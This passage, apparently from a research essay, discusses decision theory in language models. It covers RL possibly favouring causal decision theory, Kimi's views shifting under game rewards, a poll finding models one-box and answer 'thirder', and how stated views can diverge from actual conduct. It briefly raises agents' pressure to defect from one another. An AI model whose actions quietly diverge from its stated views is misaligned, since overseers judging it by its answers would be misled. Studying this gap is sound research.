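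Theory also gives a reason to expect models to act differently from the views they endorse. Anthropic cites an argument that reinforcement learning favors causal decision theory because many of its algorithms select actions that earn a high reward for the current policy. Yet the newest models tend to reject that theory when asked. A contributor to DTBench suggests that companies may not yet do much training of the relevant kind. They may also give teams of agents a shared reward, which would remove the pressure to defect. Researchers rewarded Kimi only for its choices in a game, but its opinions changed too, which suggests that conduct and stated views are not independent.

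Endorsements can be individually reasonable and still combine badly. In an informal poll, *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* found that the models all took one box in Newcomb's problem and gave the thirder answer to Sleeping Beauty. An instance that combined evidential reasoning with frequency beliefs would delegate with probability 0.53 instead of 2/3. An instance that followed functional decision theory could hold the same two opinions and still choose 2/3, because its choice, like that of Wei Dai's driver, wouldn't depend on its belief about where it is. We could distinguish these two instances by how often they delegate, but not by their poll answers.
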